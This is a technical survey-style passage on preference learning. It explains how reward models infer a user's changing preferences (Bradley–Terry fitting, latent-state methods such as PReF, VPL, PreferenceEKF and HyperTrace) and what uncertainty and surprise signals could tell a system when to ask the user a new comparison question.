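# When a preference model should ask: querying users on signs that their preferences have diverged from the model

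## How a system learns preferences from a user's choices

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from the choices they make. Chat assistants, recommender systems and robots use it because people can often say which of two things they like better even when they could not write down a rule for what they like. It produces a preference model, or reward model, which is a program that takes a possible reply, film or movement and estimates, as a number, how much a user would like it. The estimate may rest on too few past choices, and it goes out of date when the user's preferences change. The system can ask the user for a fresh choice, but questions take time and people tire of them, so the timing of questions matters.

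Suppose an assistant has worked for the same user for a year. When offered two replies, the user has usually picked the longer, more detailed one, so the assistant now writes that way by default. Then the user starts a new job, reads replies on a phone between meetings, and wants two sentences instead of six paragraphs. Nobody tells the assistant. It has at most a few hints, such as the user closing a long reply after three seconds, and these might reflect a new job or just one bad day. The assistant can keep writing long replies, switch to short ones on a guess, or show one of each and ask which is better.

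*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes nearly the same case in reverse, with a user who moves from concise answers to detailed explanations but still cares just as much about factual accuracy. Most of what the assistant learned in the old job is still true, and a system that discarded it all would have to learn it again.

### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference label is a user's answer about which of two or more options they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected labels by showing contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor picked a clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. For each usable answer, the researchers stored the two clips and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip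 or half on each for a tie. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

Labels for chat assistants are similar, but they compare text instead of video. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training. Hired annotators supply many of these labels, but products also collect them from their own users. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two replies and asked the user to choose; the replies were so alike that almost any answer would have been partly noise. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gets its labels from such side-by-side comparisons. For the user with the new job, hired annotators can't replace these labels because they know nothing about the job.

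A label carries little information. It records which of two replies the user preferred, but not whether either was good or whether the user chose based on length, tone, or a factual error in one of them.

To get from clicks to scores, a system needs a rule that links the two. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each option has a hidden score $r$, its reward, and the probability that the user picks A over B is

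$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the detailed reply scores 2 for our user and the short one scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the user picks the detailed reply. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give about 0.73, and a score of 2 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins.

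The other 27% matters for deciding when to ask. Under this model, a user who still prefers detail will pick the short reply about one time in four, so one such click is weak evidence of a new job. Three in a row would happen only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed and the answers were independent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the formula as a model of a noisy labeller. Because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, Christiano and colleagues added more noise by assuming that one answer in ten is random, with either option equally likely. That lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however far apart the scores are.

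The model makes simplifying assumptions that people violate. It implies that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only reward differences count. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that labels reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between raters. For a user whose preferences change, though, the main problem is that the standard formula ignores when each choice was made. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that a model without dates treats a change of preference as label noise.

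### Fitting the reward model and acting on it

Fitting means finding the scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible. For each label, the training software computes a loss, $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, and adjusts the model to reduce the total. Suppose the model scores the detailed reply 1 point higher than the short one. If the user picks the detailed reply, the loss is 0.31; if the user picks the short one, the loss is 1.31. The strength of the correction to the score difference equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the user's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Unexpected choices therefore change the model most. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

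In practice, a neural network computes the scores, so the model can rate replies nobody has labelled. The usual design, according to Lambert, is a language model with one small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Developers typically train it for one pass over the data, because more passes tend to overfit. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, had a reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts. One user will never supply nearly that many labels, so personal systems usually share most of the model across users and estimate only a small hidden state for each person.

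The assistant then has to act on the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest method, a language model drafts N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. The language model itself does not change. Rejection sampling goes a step further and fine-tunes the language model on the drafts that scored highest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its full form trains the language model, written $\pi$, to maximise

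$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model in training and the model it started from, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. (This divergence measures how far training has moved the language model. It has nothing to do with whether the user has changed.) Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, though it still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

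Selecting among drafts takes relatively little computation for one user. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy leave the language model frozen and choose between its replies with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to run in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But users can give feedback only on the reply they see, which makes stale preferences hard to notice. If the assistant scores detailed replies highest and shows nothing else, the user with the new job never gets a short reply to like, so the model never receives the evidence that would correct it.

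### Whether to ask, what to ask, how to update

The system has to decide whether to ask the user now, which two replies to show for comparison if it does ask, and how much to revise the model after the user answers. Readers can easily mistake a paper that improves one of these decisions for a solution to another.

Lei, He and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation-Action-Reflection*, made almost the same distinctions for conversational recommenders, which talk with a user before suggesting a song or a restaurant. Their system has to choose which attribute to ask about ("Would you like to listen to classical music?"), when to stop asking and recommend something, and how to adapt when the user says no. They argue that it should recommend when few candidates remain, when another question would add little or try the user's patience, or when it is confident the user will accept.

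Many systems address only part of the problem of when to ask a user and what to ask. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and requested labels for the pairs on which those models disagreed most. Whether to ask was hardly a decision, since the requests continued through training. The generic algorithm described by Kaufmann and colleagues also generates queries in every round. *PEARL* gives more attention to timing. The system tracks its errors in predicting each user's ratings, and when the errors rise it tries different replies and observes the reaction, without ever asking the user a question.

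*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) describes a system for training language models that decides whether to ask a labeller separately from which replies to ask about. A committee of reward models votes on the best of 20 candidate replies to each prompt. If the votes are spread more widely than a threshold, which the system resets for every batch, the prompt goes to the labeller, and a separate rule picks the pair of replies to compare. If the committee mostly agrees, the system writes the label itself. It uses these labels to train the language model but not the committee, which would otherwise be learning from its own guesses.

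The choice of question can also determine whether the user can answer it. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, includes preferences that form only when the user sees a relevant option. For example, a shopper discovers carbon-fibre running shoes halfway through the search and only then wants them. No direct question would reveal that preference earlier, because it does not exist yet. Our user may similarly be irritated by the assistant without having worked out that the length of its replies is the problem. They might not know how to answer "Have your preferences changed?" but would immediately pick one if shown a short reply next to a long one.

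An invented example shows how much the update rule matters. Suppose the model holds 40 labels comparing detailed replies with short ones: 30 from the user's old job, all favoring detail, then 10 from the new job, all favoring brevity. A standard fit weights every label equally, so detail wins 30 to 10. The fitted reward difference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and the model still predicts that the user will choose the detailed reply three times in four. The user's ten new answers have not changed which reply the model favors. Son and colleagues instead multiply each label's weight by a factor $\gamma$, below 1, for every step back in time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the 10 recent labels carry about two thirds of the total weight, and the model predicts that the user will usually choose the short reply. The drawback is that old labels lose weight even if they still reflect what the user wants, as labels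 about accuracy might. A bad update rule can therefore waste the answer to a well-timed question, and an experiment that finds no benefit from asking may show only that its update rule was bad.

### What to compare a triggered question with

Testing the claim that a system should ask users when it detects signs of change requires baseline policies for comparison. Four policies cover most of the comparisons in the literature.

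| Policy | When the system asks | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Never; it learns from behaviour alone, or not at all | The assistant watches which replies the user reads to the end |
| Random questions | As often as the system under test, with options drawn at random | The user compares two arbitrary replies, which may be equally long |
| Fixed timetable | At set intervals, whatever has happened | The user gets one comparison every Monday |
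| Questions set off by a signal | When a measure such as uncertainty or surprise crosses a threshold | The user gets a comparison after several closed replies |

These policies can differ in the content of their questions, which "random" normally describes, and in their timing, which "timetable" describes. If a system with a trigger and carefully chosen pairs outperforms one that asks random questions, the improvement may come entirely from the pairs. A fair test of the trigger compares it with a timetable that asks the same number of questions and chooses them by the same rule. Outperforming a system that never asks is even weaker evidence for the trigger, since ten extra labels should help almost any model, whenever they arrive.

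A model that never asks questions may stop learning at launch, or it may keep learning from behaviour, which can move it closer to the user's actual preferences. Christiano and colleagues tested an intermediate policy, in which the system asked all its questions at the start of training and none afterwards. Asking on a fixed schedule is close to ordinary industrial practice. Lambert describes developers who buy labels under contract and receive them in weekly batches.

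Authors use "active" and "passive" for different contrasts. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a robotics paper, the passive information is a person's demonstration of the task, and the robot is active when it asks questions. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the passive robot also asks questions, but picks them at random. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses "passive exploration" to mean sampling both replies directly from the language model and asking a rater to compare them, and Singhal and colleagues use "passive" in much the same way. A finding that active learning beats passive learning can therefore mean that questions work better than demonstrations, or only that well-chosen questions work better than less carefully chosen ones. From here on, active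 querying means that the system decides when to ask, what to ask, or both, and passive learning means that labels or behaviour arrive without the system choosing them. Random and timetabled questions are referred to as such.

The vocabulary is mixed because the methods come from several fields. Models of paired choice go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces them from there through ranking methods to language models. Much of the work on choosing questions comes from robotics. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, a robot shows a person two possible movements, selecting the pair whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty. Work on recommender systems contributed the choice between asking and acting. Bandit theory, the mathematics of trying options while learning which work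 best, contributed ways to explore options and forget old data. Language-model training brought reward models to millions of users.

The full loop combines these parts by detecting a divergence, asking the user a question and updating the model. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) comes close, with simulated users who change their preferences partway through a session, but it compares ways of choosing the question and does not address whether to ask. *AERO* has a trigger, but it responds to disagreement about a prompt, and the labeller's preferences do not change. *PEARL* monitors changes in the user's preferences, then experiments with replies instead of asking.

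## Representing a user's preferences as a hidden state

Many people can share one reward model only if some part of it differs from user to user. That part is the latent, or hidden, state, which describes what a given user currently prefers. It is a list of numbers in most systems and a few plain sentences in one. The state can't be observed directly, so the system starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the states a new user might have, and updates it into a posterior as the user answers questions.

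The basic rule for the revision is Bayes' theorem. If $z$ is the state and $a_1,\dots,a_t$ are the answers so far,

$$p(z \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \;\propto\; p(z)\prod_{s=1}^{t} P(a_s \mid z)$$

A state gains probability when it makes the user's actual answers likely. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) studies a simple case in which the state is one of a short list of types. For example, patients with the same subtype of a disease might all rank the available treatments in the same order. The posterior over types comes from multiplying each type's prior probability by the probabilities it gives to the user's answers. Shuffling the answers leaves this posterior unchanged, which makes sense only if the user had the same preferences throughout.

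### Estimating the state from a few answers

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a user by a short vector of weights, $\lambda$. Their system, PReF, scores a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1\phi_1(x,y) + \lambda_2\phi_2(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_J\phi_J(x,y)$$

All users share the neural network that computes the base scores $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_J$, but each user has their own weights. If one base score measured length and another accuracy, the user in the running example might have had weights of 1 and 2 in the old job and −1 and 2 in the new one. The change of job would alter only the length weight, and what the system had learned about accuracy would still hold. In practice, the base scores may not correspond to qualities we can name, because PReF extracts them from a large table of which users preferred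 which replies.

When a new user answers questions, PReF freezes the network and fits $\lambda$ by logistic regression, with a penalty that discourages large weights. It refits after each answer, using all the answers so far and counting them equally. It also computes how tightly the answers pin the weights down, through a matrix called the Hessian:

$$H = \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\,\Delta\phi_s^{\top} + cI$$

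Here $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in base scores between the two replies in question $s$, $p_s$ is the model's predicted probability that the user picks the first reply, and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. A large $H$ means a narrow range of plausible weights. The user's answers affect $H$ only by moving $\lambda$ and therefore $p_s$, so the range depends mostly on how many questions the user has answered and what those questions compared.

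Variational Preference Learning, or VPL, drops the assumption that a user's reward is a weighted sum. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, feed the state $z$ into the reward network along with the reply, so that the same reply can score high for one user and low for another. The probability of a choice is the Bradley–Terry formula with $z$ added:

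$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{e^{r(A,z)}}{e^{r(A,z)}+e^{r(B,z)}}$$

To fit this model directly, the training software would have to average over every possible $z$ for every user, which is infeasible. VPL therefore trains a second network, the encoder, to guess $z$ from a few of a user's labels. The encoder turns each labelled pair into a vector, combines the vectors, and returns a Gaussian distribution over $z$, with a mean (the best guess) and a variance (how uncertain the guess is). Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the quantity that training maximises in a compact form:

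$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The training software picks a user $h$, gives the encoder some of that user's labels $D_h$, and draws $z$ from the Gaussian $q$ that the encoder outputs. The first term increases with the probability that the two networks, using that $z$, assign to the user's choice of $y_w over y_l$. The second term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution. With $\beta = 1$, the expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels, so training can maximize it instead of the log-probability itself, which is infeasible to compute.

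Once trained, VPL needs no further fitting for a new user. The encoder takes the user's labels (two to eight in the language-model experiments) and returns a posterior in a single pass. When the user answers another question, the system runs the encoder again with the new label included. Poddar and colleagues treat the labels as a set, so the encoder receives no information about their order.

Two findings suggest checking the encoder's variance before relying on it as a measure of uncertainty. Poddar and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for their larger language dataset, UltraFeedback-P. This removes the penalty, so nothing in the objective rewards the encoder for keeping its Gaussian wide when the labels are ambiguous. Kim and Kim found that VPL can suffer from posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns nearly the same Gaussian, mean included, for everyone and the reward network ignores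 it. On a dataset with four types of user, this happened at all three settings of $\beta$ they tried, with reward models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They attribute the collapse to noisy labels and a reward network that can predict most choices from the text alone.

Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected reply in every pair of a user's labels, as though the user had reversed every preference, and running the encoder on the result. The mean changes sign if the encoder is working and stays the same if it has collapsed. A system that monitored a collapsed state would therefore detect no change even if the user's preferences completely reversed. In a working encoder, the variance barely changes under the swap, so a complete reversal would show up in the mean but not in the uncertainty. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*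 (2026) reports a failure that is easier to spot, in which VPL's encoder began to output "not a number" and training broke down on two simulated robot tasks.

### Ten old answers and three contrary ones

PReF and VPL both assume that the state stays fixed while the user answers. An invented example shows what happens when this assumption is false. A user compares a detailed reply with a short one thirteen times, choosing the detailed reply all ten times in the old job and the short reply all three times in the new job. The state is a single number, $\lambda$, equal to the detailed reply's reward minus the short one's. The fit uses PReF's method with a penalty strength of 1.

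| Answers so far | Estimate of $\lambda$ | Predicted chance of choosing detail | Standard deviation of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for detail | 1.63 | 84% | 0.65 |
| 10 for detail, then 3 more for detail | 1.82 | 86% | 0.62 |
| 10 for detail, then 3 for brevity | 0.86 | 70% | 0.52 |

The model still ranks the detailed reply higher, here at 70%, as it did in the earlier example with 30 old labels and 10 new ones. The user would have to pick the short reply eleven times before the ranking changed.

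The last column is more troubling. The standard deviation, which measures the model's uncertainty about $\lambda$, falls from 0.65 to 0.52 after three answers that contradict everything before them. The model even ends up more certain than it does after three answers that agree. This happens because the Hessian contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The contrary answers move the prediction towards one half, so the formula treats each comparison, including the old ones, as more informative about $\lambda$.

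The arithmetic is correct. If the three short choices had been scattered among the ten detailed ones, the right conclusion would have been that the user mildly prefers detail, and thirteen answers are better evidence for that than ten. But the model cannot represent the other explanation, that the user strongly preferred detail and now strongly prefers brevity, so it has to treat the new answers as noise.

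VPL has the same problem for a different reason. Poddar and colleagues tested its tolerance for careless users by flipping some of the labels they gave to the encoder, and it still predicted preferences better than earlier methods with a quarter of the labels flipped. This tolerance is useful if the contrary labels are mistakes, but a user who has just changed jobs might also give three contrary labels in thirteen, or 23%. An encoder that ignores the order of the labels can't distinguish this user from a careless one, so making it more tolerant of scattered errors will also make it slower to detect a change.

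The common and sensible rule of asking whenever uncertainty about the user is high can therefore fail badly, because it makes the system less inclined to ask after the user changes than before. The model's prediction errors still show the change. At the estimate the model held after ten answers, each choice of the short reply had a probability of 16%, and three in a row had a probability of about 0.4%. A system could also fit the first ten answers and the last three separately, which gives $\lambda = 1.63$ and $\lambda = -0.88$, a gap that disappears when the model pools them.

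### Letting the state move

The alternative is to use a model in which the user's preferences can change. Before each new answer, the system spreads some probability onto states the user might have moved to since the last answer, which is called the prediction step. It then updates on the new answer as usual.

Suppose the model has two states, one in which the user picks the detailed reply 88% of the time and one in which the user picks the short reply 88% of the time, with a 5% chance of a switch between one answer and the next. After the ten old answers, the model gives the detail state a probability of 99%. The three contrary answers lower that to 69%, then 22%, then 4%. The model now predicts a 19% chance that the user will choose the detailed reply, compared with 70% for the fixed model given the same thirteen answers.

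The drawback is that the model is easier to mislead. One careless click from a user whose preferences have not changed lowers the probability of the detail state from 99% to 69%. The probability recovers to 94% if the next answer is normal, but a system that acted on the click immediately would have switched to short replies by mistake. The 5% figure is also an assumption, and it determines how much contrary evidence is required to change the model's estimate.

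Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, build a richer version of this model for self-driving cars. They assume that a person has several moods, such as cooperative and competitive, and that each mood has its own reward weights over features like speed and distance from the nearest car. What the person has just been through affects which mood comes next. A calm driver whom another car cuts off may think that a more aggressive driver would have closed the gap, and become one. The probability of moving from mood $i$ to mood $j$ after a stretch of driving $\xi$ is

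$$P(i \to j \mid \xi) \;\propto\; G_{ij}\; e^{\,v_j\cdot\phi(\xi)}$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of what happened, $v_j$ says how strongly each feature pushes the person towards mood $j$, and $G_{ij}$ is a designer's prior on how natural the move is. A designer could, for instance, forbid a jump from defensive to aggressive driving that skips the neutral mood.

A single comparison can't reveal such a rule, so Basu and colleagues ask their questions in chains. The user watches an opening clip, chooses between two continuations of it, then chooses between two continuations of the chosen one. The second choice shows how the first episode affected the user. The moods are unobserved, so the update sums the probability of the answers over every possible sequence of moods and revises the distribution over the reward weights and the push weights $v$ together. Basu and colleagues describe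 the same problem as in the example above, that a learner using single comparisons and assuming one fixed reward function treats a change of mood as noise.

Their model only covers movement among a fixed list of moods, with fixed weights within each mood and a fixed rule for moving between them. The version they implement has two moods and treats all moves as equally natural, so $G$ drops out of the formula and the next mood depends only on the last clip, not on the previous mood. That suits a driver's flash of irritation but not a new job, which lasts and isn't caused by anything the assistant showed the user. If the user comes to want something that no mood on the list describes, the model will fit the nearest mood it has.

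PreferenceEKF, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), handles gradual change instead of jumps. It treats the reward network's parameters as the hidden state and tracks them with an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to follow moving objects from noisy measurements. Filtering thousands of parameters would be too slow, so Zhou and Biyik first find a smaller set of directions to search. They train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, save 200 snapshots of its parameters during training, and extract the 200 main directions in which the parameters moved. The state is a position along those directions and describes one person's reward function, with no network shared between users.

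The filter holds a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and processes each answer in two steps:

$$\text{predict:}\quad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma + U \qquad\qquad \text{update:}\quad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,(y-\hat{y}),\quad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - KSK^{\top}$$

In the prediction step, the mean stays the same and the uncertainty grows by a small amount $U$ to allow for drift. In the update, $y$ is the user's answer and $\hat{y}$ is the Bradley–Terry probability the model gave it. The difference between them moves the mean, and the gain matrix $K$ determines how far. $S$ is the variance the filter expected in the prediction error. The system can discard the answer after the update because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ contain everything it will use later. PReF and VPL have to keep the labels and reprocess them all.

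PreferenceEKF allows the state to change, but only slightly with the settings Zhou and Biyik use. The initial variance is 0.07 in each direction, and drift adds 0.0001 with each answer. Over their full budget of 60 questions, that adds 0.006, less than a tenth of the initial variance. They chose the drift value mainly to prevent overfitting, and their simulated users do not change. Raising it is not a simple fix, because a higher value makes the filter discount recent answers as well as old ones. They report that with much higher values the model failed to learn at all.

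A second obstacle is that the gain depends on how sharply the predicted probability responds to the parameters, and a prediction near 0% or 100% hardly responds. Zhou and Biyik point out that the filter makes small updates, or none, when its predictions are confident. In a one-parameter version with their settings, an answer that contradicts a 98% prediction moves the estimate only about a sixth as far as an answer to a comparison predicted at 50%. Ordinary logistic regression instead makes its largest corrections after the most surprising answers. The difference arises because the filter assumes the same amount of noise in every answer, whereas the variance of a yes-or-no answer shrinks as its probability approaches 0% or 100%. The filter may therefore be slow to respond when preferences change in a user whose answers it had predicted with near certainty.

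A Gaussian also has only one peak. After three contrary answers, it is plausible either that the user's preference has changed or that it is the same and the answers were noisy. The posterior should have a peak at each of the two preferences and little probability in between, which is a good reason to ask another question. PreferenceEKF has to place a single peak somewhere between the two. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge this limitation when discussing labels from several people who disagree, and suggest particle filters, which represent the posterior as a collection of weighted guesses that can cluster in more than one place.

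### Guesses in plain language

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, use a procedure modelled on a particle filter in which each guess is a sentence. Their system keeps five hypotheses about the user, such as that the user wants concise implementation details or prefers more cautious wording, and gives each one a weight. When the user picks one of several replies, a language model scores every reply as it would appeal to a user who fitted hypothesis $k$. The Bradley–Terry rule converts those scores into a probability $\hat{P}$ for the reply the user actually picked, and the weight changes accordingly:

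$$w_k^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; w_k^{\text{old}} \times \hat{P}(\text{observed choice} \mid \text{hypothesis } k)$$

Taken alone, this is Bayes' theorem for a fixed state, and it would do badly when a user makes ten detailed choices and then three short ones. Suppose one hypothesis is that the user wants detail, another is that the user wants brevity, and each assigns an 88% probability to the matching reply. If they begin with equal weights, the brevity hypothesis has about one part in 500 million of the weight after the ten detailed choices, and the three short choices raise that to about one part in a million.

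HyperTrace can adapt because it also rewrites its hypotheses. Before reweighting, a language model revises or replaces each of the five in light of the new evidence. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the system resamples, keeping the better-supported ones. It then merges hypotheses that have become too similar and fills the empty places with new ones about aspects of preference that the others do not cover. This can restore a brevity hypothesis that was lost during the old job, or add a preference that nobody anticipated, which the moods of Basu and colleagues could not represent. However, the weights no longer have a clear meaning, because under the published formula a rewritten hypothesis inherits the weight of the one it replaced, even though the language model never scored it against the earlier choices.

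The system also has a longer memory. At the end of a session it blends the final weights into a stored set of hypotheses, each tagged with a topic, using

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,w, \qquad \alpha = (1-e^{-n})\sqrt{1-\mathcal{H}}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices that carried usable evidence and $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 (all on one hypothesis) to 1 (all equal). Three usable choices that leave the weights fairly concentrated, with $\mathcal{H} = 0.36$, give $\alpha = 0.76$. One short, decisive session therefore counts for three times as much as the stored weights. That would help the user with the new job, but a single bad day could have the same effect. The topic tags limit the damage, since the system retrieves stored hypotheses according to the subject of the conversation.

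Shen and colleagues add a filter that skips exchanges with no useful evidence, such as greetings, which removed 49% of the exchanges in one of their two datasets. They also restart the retrieval of stored hypotheses when the system detects a major change of topic. This is the only explicit change detector in the five models. It could miss the change in the running example, because the user with a new job may ask about the same subjects as before.

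A cruder way to let any of these models track change is to give it only recent evidence. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this for an artificial agent that has to balance competing goals of its own, such as saving energy and waiting its turn. An encoder much like VPL's infers the current weights of the goals from a short window of recent events. No user supplies labels there, but a designer could similarly show VPL's encoder only the user's last few answers. With a window of three, the encoder would infer that the user wants short replies, but it would lose older labels that still hold. Discounting old labels has a similar drawback.

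### Which signs of divergence each model can supply

The choice of hidden state limits what a system can later measure. The table lists the signals that follow from each design.

| Model | Hidden state | Can it change between answers? | Signals a system could compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Weights on shared base scores | No; every refit counts all answers equally | Width of the range of plausible weights; error in predicting the latest answer; gap between fits to old and recent answers |
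| VPL | Gaussian over a user vector | No; the encoder treats labels as an undated set | Width of the Gaussian; how far one answer moves it; gap between encodings of old and recent labels |
| Reward dynamics | Current mood, plus fixed weights for each mood | Yes, among the listed moods | Probability that the mood has changed; error in predicting the latest answer |
| HyperTrace | Five weighted sentences | Yes, through reweighting and rewriting | How evenly the weights are spread; how far one choice shifts them |
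| PreferenceEKF | Gaussian over 200 directions in a network's parameters | Yes, by slow drift | Width of the Gaussian; prediction error compared with the error the filter expected; how far one answer moves the mean |

None of these models uses any of the signals to decide whether to ask. PReF, reward dynamics and PreferenceEKF ask in every round until the questions run out, and use the posterior to choose what to ask. VPL uses the posterior to choose a batch of questions for a new user. HyperTrace learns from choices the user makes anyway.

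The distance between two states can misrepresent how much a user's preferences have changed. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the weights and base scores in PReF are not unique, because applying an invertible transformation to one and a matching transformation to the other leaves every prediction the same. A gap of 2.5 between old and new weights could therefore be a gap of 0.5 in an equivalent version of the model. The coordinates of VPL's user vector and PreferenceEKF's parameter directions have no natural scale either. It is safer to apply both states to the same reply pairs and measure how often, and by how much, their predicted choices differ.

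## Uncertainty, surprise and change: what a divergence signal measures

When the user with the new job clicks on a short reply, a system can compute at least four numbers: how uncertain it was about the user beforehand, how improbable the click was under its model, how far the click moves the posterior, and how much better the click fits a changed user than an unchanged one. The first measures uncertainty and the other three measure surprise. Some can be high while others are low, and only the last directly compares the hypothesis that the user has changed with the hypothesis that they haven't.

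### Uncertainty that more labels would reduce

The simplest signal is the width of the posterior. For a single number such as $\lambda$, the detailed reply's reward minus the short one's, the usual measure of width is the variance. For a state with a short list of possible values, such as the driver's moods in Basu and colleagues' model, the usual measure is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

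Entropy is zero when one mood has all the probability and largest when all moods are equally likely. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

A system usually needs to know how uncertain it is about the replies in front of the user, not about the whole state. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, covers the two main methods. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $z$, the uncertainty about a reply is

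$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian from the previous section, which grows as labels accumulate. The value is large when few of the labelled comparisons resembled this one. Like Christiano and colleagues' way of choosing questions, the other method measures disagreement within an ensemble of $K$ separately trained reward models:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k-\bar r\big)^2}$$

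The measured disagreement in an ensemble can be high even when its members predict the same choice. For example, one member might score two replies 102 and 101 while another scores them 2 and 1. Only the difference between a member's two scores affects its prediction, but the disagreement formula still gives a very high value. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps every member's scores centred on zero.

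Neither formula measures how unpredictable the user's next answer is, because part of that comes from randomness in the answers themselves. If $a$ is the answer and $z$ the latent state, the total splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(a)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(a;z)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(a\mid z)\big]}_{\text{randomness}}$$

The last term is the entropy that would remain if the system knew the state exactly, averaged over the states it considers possible. Suppose two states are equally likely. If the user would pick the detailed reply 50% of the time in both, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it from randomness in the user's choice. If the user would pick it 95% of the time in one state and 5% in the other, the overall prediction is still 50% and the total 0.69, but only 0.20 comes from randomness. The other 0.49 is epistemic, and a single answer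 would remove most of it.

What counts as randomness depends on the model's inputs. If our user wants short replies on the phone and long ones at a desk, the model will treat the difference as noise unless its inputs include which device is in use.

Epistemic uncertainty is a good reason to ask a question, but it is a poor sign of change, as the example of ten old answers and three contrary ones showed. *RewardUQ* uses a simplified Hessian that depends only on which replies the user compared, so the user's answers don't affect the width of its uncertainty estimate. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) behaves similarly. Its encoder turns each label into a Gaussian and combines the Gaussians by adding their precisions (one divided by the variance). Every precision is positive,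 so each new label narrows the user's posterior, even if it contradicts all the others.

A wide posterior is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues describe one user with three consistent labels and an uncertainty of 0.75, and another with ten labels spread over five styles and an uncertainty of 0.56. The model needs to ask the first user more questions, but the second may simply have varied tastes, and the uncertainty value alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

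Uncertainty estimates vary in quality. *RewardUQ* tested four methods on several datasets and model sizes, and none was best throughout. Starting from a model already tuned to score replies often mattered more than the choice of method, and the gains from larger models diminished, apparently because those models were more overconfident. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar subjects and found that two of the models it compared gave roughly the same uncertainty in every domain, so a trigger built on either would not detect unfamiliar subjects.

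### Shannon, Bayesian and Bayes-factor surprise

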